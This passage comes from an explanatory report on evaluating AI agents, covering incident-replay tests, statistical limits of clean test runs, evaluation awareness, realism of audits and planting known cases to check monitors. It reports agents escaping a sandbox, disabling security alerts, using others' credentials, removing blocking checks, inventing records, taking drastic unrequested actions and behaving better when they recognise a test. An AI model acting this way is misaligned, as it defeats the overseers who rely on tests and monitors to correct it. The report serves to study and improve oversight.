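Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the safeguards to see which ones the tests would catch. The tests caught 51, and none of the other changes let the recorded unsafe action through. No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the changes, because each recording contains only one input. For instance, a recorded refund of £48,213 can't show whether someone has raised a limit from £500 to £5,000, because it is above both limits, but varying the amount would.

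### Fixing only what has already happened

A growing collection of incident tests can make an agent look safer than it is. The blogger thezvi makes this criticism of the July case in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. He argues that OpenAI mostly got better at catching the model's attempts without removing its motivation to make them, and that it didn't explain how it would catch behaviours it hadn't anticipated. OpenAI replayed environments where it already knew the model had misbehaved, so the result doesn't show whether it would catch unanticipated behaviours. However, OpenAI does report that improving on its incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That is the right thing to measure, but OpenAI published no figures.

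The shop can check for overfitting by counting wrong refunds before and after a fix. If refunds taken from the wrong order disappear and the total falls, the tests have helped. If the total stays the same because new kinds of error have replaced the old one, the agent may have learned little more than how to pass the tests.

Someone also has to notice an incident before it can become a test. Researchers at OpenAI use language models to search past conversations for users whose mood worsens, judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong, and group the results by theme. This can reveal problems that nobody reported. It would be unlikely to find the £240 refund, because that customer was probably happy with the outcome.

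### What full records cost in privacy

Full replay needs names, addresses, messages and payment details, which a thief would also want. The risk of theft grows when the shop copies this data into a test system that more people can open. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping versioned records for audit while redacting personal data and collecting less of it. Chawla and Koul's software removes secrets before it stores anything.

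But redaction can remove the cause of a failure. If software replaces every name with the same blank, an error caused by two customers having similar names won't recur in the replay. Redacting an address would also remove any hostile text hidden in that field. Consistently replacing each name with the same invented name, similar in form to the original, preserves more of the original problem.

Respecting privacy also limits what the operator can learn. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For the ChatGPT forecasts, they left out business accounts and temporary chats. They also left out conversations with attached files because their software couldn't process the files. The forecasts may be less accurate for the excluded traffic.

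A test that keeps only what caused the failure is much less of a privacy problem, because it can use an invented customer. The shop could delete full records after 30 days and keep these reduced tests for as long as they are useful. But if a customer first disputed a refund after two months, the shop would have no session to replay. Keeping records of large refunds for longer would cover the most expensive disputes without keeping every conversation that long.

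## What test results can and cannot show about live behaviour

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent through 3,000 simulated refunds and finds no double payment. If the agent pays twice at a true rate $p$ and the $n$ runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

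The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded. After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could therefore still be 0.1 per cent. That rate would mean one double refund a day for a shop with 1,000 refund conversations a day, and 1,000 failures a day for a company whose agents handle a million daily sessions.

Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs. At 2.6 minutes per run, the average in Iannillo and colleagues' fault-injection study, that is almost 15 years of agent time.

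The bound is also too low if the runs resemble one another. If the 3,000 runs were 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the agent either always or never fails on a given task, the shop has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the bound is about 10 per cent. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound doubles.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to sessions like the tested ones. Let $u$ be the share of live sessions of a kind that the tests never include. Then

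$$p_{\text{live}} = (1-u)\,p_{\text{tested}} + u\,p_{\text{untested}},$$

and a clean record limits only $p_{\text{tested}}$. If 2 per cent of customers complain about two orders at once, no test covers this, and the agent gets half of these refunds wrong, the live failure rate is at least 1 per cent. That is ten times the bound, and three million more tests of the old kind would not reveal it.

### What a test environment leaves out

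Test sessions are usually shorter than live ones, so they can miss behaviour that takes longer to appear. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of a benchmark task only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission to a public code repository. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one and published the submission. A half-hour test would not have recorded the breach.

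Test data is also tidier than live data. *AlphaEval* (2026) built 94 tasks from the requirements of seven companies and kept the vague requests, mixed kinds of input and long deliverables. The best agent set-up averaged 64.41, so such work is hard, but without scores for the same agents on tidied versions of the tasks, we can't tell how much the untidiness adds to the difficulty.

Some differences between tests and live use are deliberate. A test agent's credentials work only in the simulation, so the test can't show what the agent would do with wider access.

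A simulation also leaves out colleagues and other systems. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how a user told an OpenAI agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and switched off security alerts. This failure could not have occurred in a test environment without a monitoring system.

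Live use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods, which may account for some of the variation. Either way, a test that matched live traffic last month may no longer match it.

### The same models in test and in use

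Few studies have measured how often the same model fails in a test and in real work. One, published by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen on 3 November 2026, tested whether six models heed warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from anonymised Codex logs. According to Infobae, every model did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. An operator who relied on the test would have underestimated how well the models heed warnings in real work.

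The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent when it thought the test was about resisting hostile instructions, presumably because it took the warning for a planted instruction. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so some of the gap between the two may come from differences in difficulty.

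Williams and colleagues provide a second comparison, for chat rather than agents. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, the live rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Results on the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of these cases, about what chance would give, while replaying ordinary traffic predicted it in 12. This suggests that difficult prompts, though useful for finding failures, are a poor guide to whether live failures will become more common.

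### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. In an experimental OpenAI training run reported in September 2025, the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. This rate is a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model does not always voice its awareness.

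Asking a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test gives something closer to an upper bound on its ability to recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation served a real need, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and each company's newest model outperformed its older ones.

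These scores depend on details of the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. Which model wrote a real-use transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, and all the judging models rated transcripts by Claude models as more realistic than others. A model can therefore appear more or less aware depending on which models wrote the transcripts it read.

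Neither measure shows what the model recognised during the task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model asked afterwards may recognise a test that it hadn't noticed while answering. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for an internal signal that distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such a signal in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. The signal shows that a model represents the difference, but not that it behaves differently as a result.

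Standard tests are especially easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own sessions, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the sessions from each standard test as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of live conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Li and colleagues reported lower figures, probably because both their tests and their real transcripts included coding sessions, which made the two harder to tell apart.

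Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

An agent's awareness that it is being tested distorts the result only if it changes the agent's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempts agents to cheat. The agent took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. If an agent recognised 80 per cent of tests without being told and reacted as strongly as Fable 5.2, testing would show a shortcut rate of about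 12 per cent when the live rate was 34 per cent.

This work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently from letting it work that out for itself.

Anthropic has a broader measure for the related model Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the model's internal activity during simulated audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Operators need that information to correct the audit results.

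Hsu and Arnesen's study suggests that the direction in which test awareness shifts a model's behaviour depends on what the model thinks the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, support this with an experiment on Qwen3-32B, an open model. They sorted the model's remarks about tests by whether it thought someone was testing its ability to follow instructions or testing its limits, and found that it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. When they inserted such thoughts at the start of the model's reasoning, 10 of 11 versions moved compliance in the expected direction. The two effects can cancel in an average, so a small overall effect doesn't show that test awareness is harmless.

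Other studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which compliance changed by more than 1 per cent in only five, and another study in which voiced awareness made little difference. The first study dates from 2025, and peralice's results for two successive model versions suggest that older models may be a poor guide to newer ones.

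Researchers can suppress a model's internal signal for "test" to see whether it behaves differently when less aware of being tested, but the suppression may also affect refusals directly. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly and other results hardly changed, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes a narrower intervention that still kept a model from mentioning tests but brought back some of its refusals. Part of the change in earlier experiments may therefore have come from the method rather than from the loss of awareness.

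### Making tests harder to recognise

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes audits in which one model tests another, the target, by playing the user and the tools. The auditing model drafts four versions of each move. A copy of the target criticises anything that looks artificial in each draft, the auditor revises each draft twice, and the copy picks the most realistic version.

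The researchers measured the result by showing one audit transcript and one real transcript to another copy of the target and asking it which was more realistic. If the imitation were perfect, the copy would choose the audit in half of these comparisons.

| Target | Ordinary audits that won | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
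| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Every model improved, but all remained far from 50 per cent. Running the target inside a coding agent's real software also helped. In coding tests on GPT-5.5, this raised the share from 0.1 to 3 per cent, and adding criticism and revision raised it to 9 per cent. The revisions also shifted some audits away from the behaviour they were meant to test, most of all for GPT-5.5.

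The more realistic audits also revealed different faults. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour was drastic, unrequested action, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. In the realistic ones, it could reach a responsible person and raised the problem with them instead. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the realistic audits. It went along with harmful steps when they were part of routine work, though it had refused them when the audit stated the harm openly. The same unrealistic test can therefore exaggerate one fault and hide another.

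Audits that continue a real session seem to work better than audits invented from scratch. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and let an auditing model continue them. In comparisons with other real sessions, their judge preferred the continued sessions 42 per cent of the time, the original sessions 43 per cent of the time, and the invented audits 29 per cent of the time. The judge was not a copy of the target, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

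The agents showed possible awareness of a test in five of 900 continued sessions, compared with one of 100 untouched ones. The audits still found faults, such as agents using a colleague's credentials without permission in 1 to 6 per cent of the relevant sessions, depending on the model. But each continuation lasted at most three exchanges, so the method would miss a fault that takes an hour to appear.

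Tests that replay live traffic come closest to real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of Williams and colleagues' replays as tests, almost the same share as for live conversations. Outside evaluators usually don't have live traffic to replay. When the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that a newer model may recognise a test environment that seemed real to its predecessor, and that inconsistent tool results can reveal that even a replay is a test. The shop would have to measure realism again with each new model.

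### Planting known cases in live monitoring

If a monitor raises no alerts for a month, the agent may be behaving safely, or the monitor may be missing all of its bad behaviour. The operator can find out by planting known bad cases and checking whether the monitor flags them.

Staff take a faulty session, such as one with a £240 refund for £60 headphones, and insert its records into the telemetry that the monitor reads. No money moves, because the session exists only as records. A separate list identifies the planted sessions so that the shop can exclude them from its accounts and its baseline, but the people who review alarms don't see the list. An action classifier has to receive an actual tool call, so testing one also requires software that stops the call before it reaches the payment service.

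If the monitor flags 45 of 50 planted sessions, its measured recall is 90 per cent, with a plausible range of 79 to 96. The shop can also record when each alarm came and what the reviewer did, which gives it the detection delay and response time that a test on stored data does not provide.

Measured recall depends on the mix of planted cases. Suppose the monitor catches 95 per cent of refunds that exceed the total value of the customer's orders, but only 20 per cent of refunds that use the price of a different order by the same customer. If 90 per cent of the planted cases are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, measured recall is 87.5 per cent. If 70 per cent of real failures are of the second kind and the rest are of the first, live recall is 42.5 per cent. Planting more cases in the same proportions would make the measured figure more precise but would not correct this difference.

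Planted cases tend to be failures that somebody has already thought of, often the person who wrote the monitor's rules. Cases written by a language model may also be easier to spot than real failures, as with synthetic anomalies in training data. A language-model monitor might even recognise a planted session as artificial. Past incidents are a better source, but they include only failures that someone noticed.

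Williams and colleagues knew of only one new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, the use of a browser as a calculator, which began with GPT-5.1. Their automated audit would have found it before release, but they call this limited evidence because it is a single, fairly common behaviour. The same kind of audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's live traffic, but one success is little basis for estimating how many rarer faults it would miss.

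The shop should therefore report recall separately for each kind of planted case and compare it with the share of failures behind justified customer complaints that the monitor had already flagged. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of planted cases but only half of those failures, the planted cases are probably too easy.

### Cheap faults or false confidence

People who build automated tests argue that even an artificial test is worthwhile if it finds real faults at low cost. Good evidence shows that such tests find faults. Dong and colleagues found many using only simulated web pages. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records.

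Running more attempts can also be a better use of money than making tests more realistic. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar budget on longer audits with several branches, the worst branch showed more worrying behaviour than the realistic audits did. They recommend this approach for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, since current models rarely seem to game such audits. But a fault found this way may depend on an unusual set-up, as with GPT-5.5's emails to regulators, so the shop should reproduce it under realistic conditions before estimating how often it happens.

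Dong and colleagues themselves warn, however, that an agent may pass a test only because the test could not have produced a failure, which creates "a false sense of safety". They filtered out impossible tests, but this doesn't add any tests that were missing. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only under the full range of real use, and OpenAI's long-running model is a clear example.

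Evaluation awareness strengthens this argument. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's 2026 risk report, in which the company accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that this weakens the evidence from behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would be unreliable.

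These studies are good evidence that a passed test can mislead, but much weaker evidence that passing makes operators careless, because none of them measured whether teams monitor their agents less after a good result.

The two positions are compatible, because a failure and a pass provide different amounts of information. Suppose one new version in five has a serious fault, and a test suite fails 60 per cent of faulty versions and, by mistake, 5 per cent of sound ones. A version that fails then has a 75 per cent chance of being faulty, and one that passes has a 9.5 per cent chance, about half the original 20 per cent. If the agent recognises most of the tests and behaves well in them, the suite might fail only 10 per cent of faulty versions. A version that passes would then have a 19 per cent chance of being faulty, so the operator would learn almost nothing from the pass.

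To make this calculation, an operator needs an estimate of how many faulty versions the suite would catch. The shop could get one by running the suite on old versions with known faults that weren't used to build the suite. It should also record the test conditions beside each pass, for example "no double refunds in 3,000 runs, each with one order and at most 20 steps". A manager who reads that before the holiday season, when many customers have several open orders, can see that the tests didn't cover customers with more than one order.
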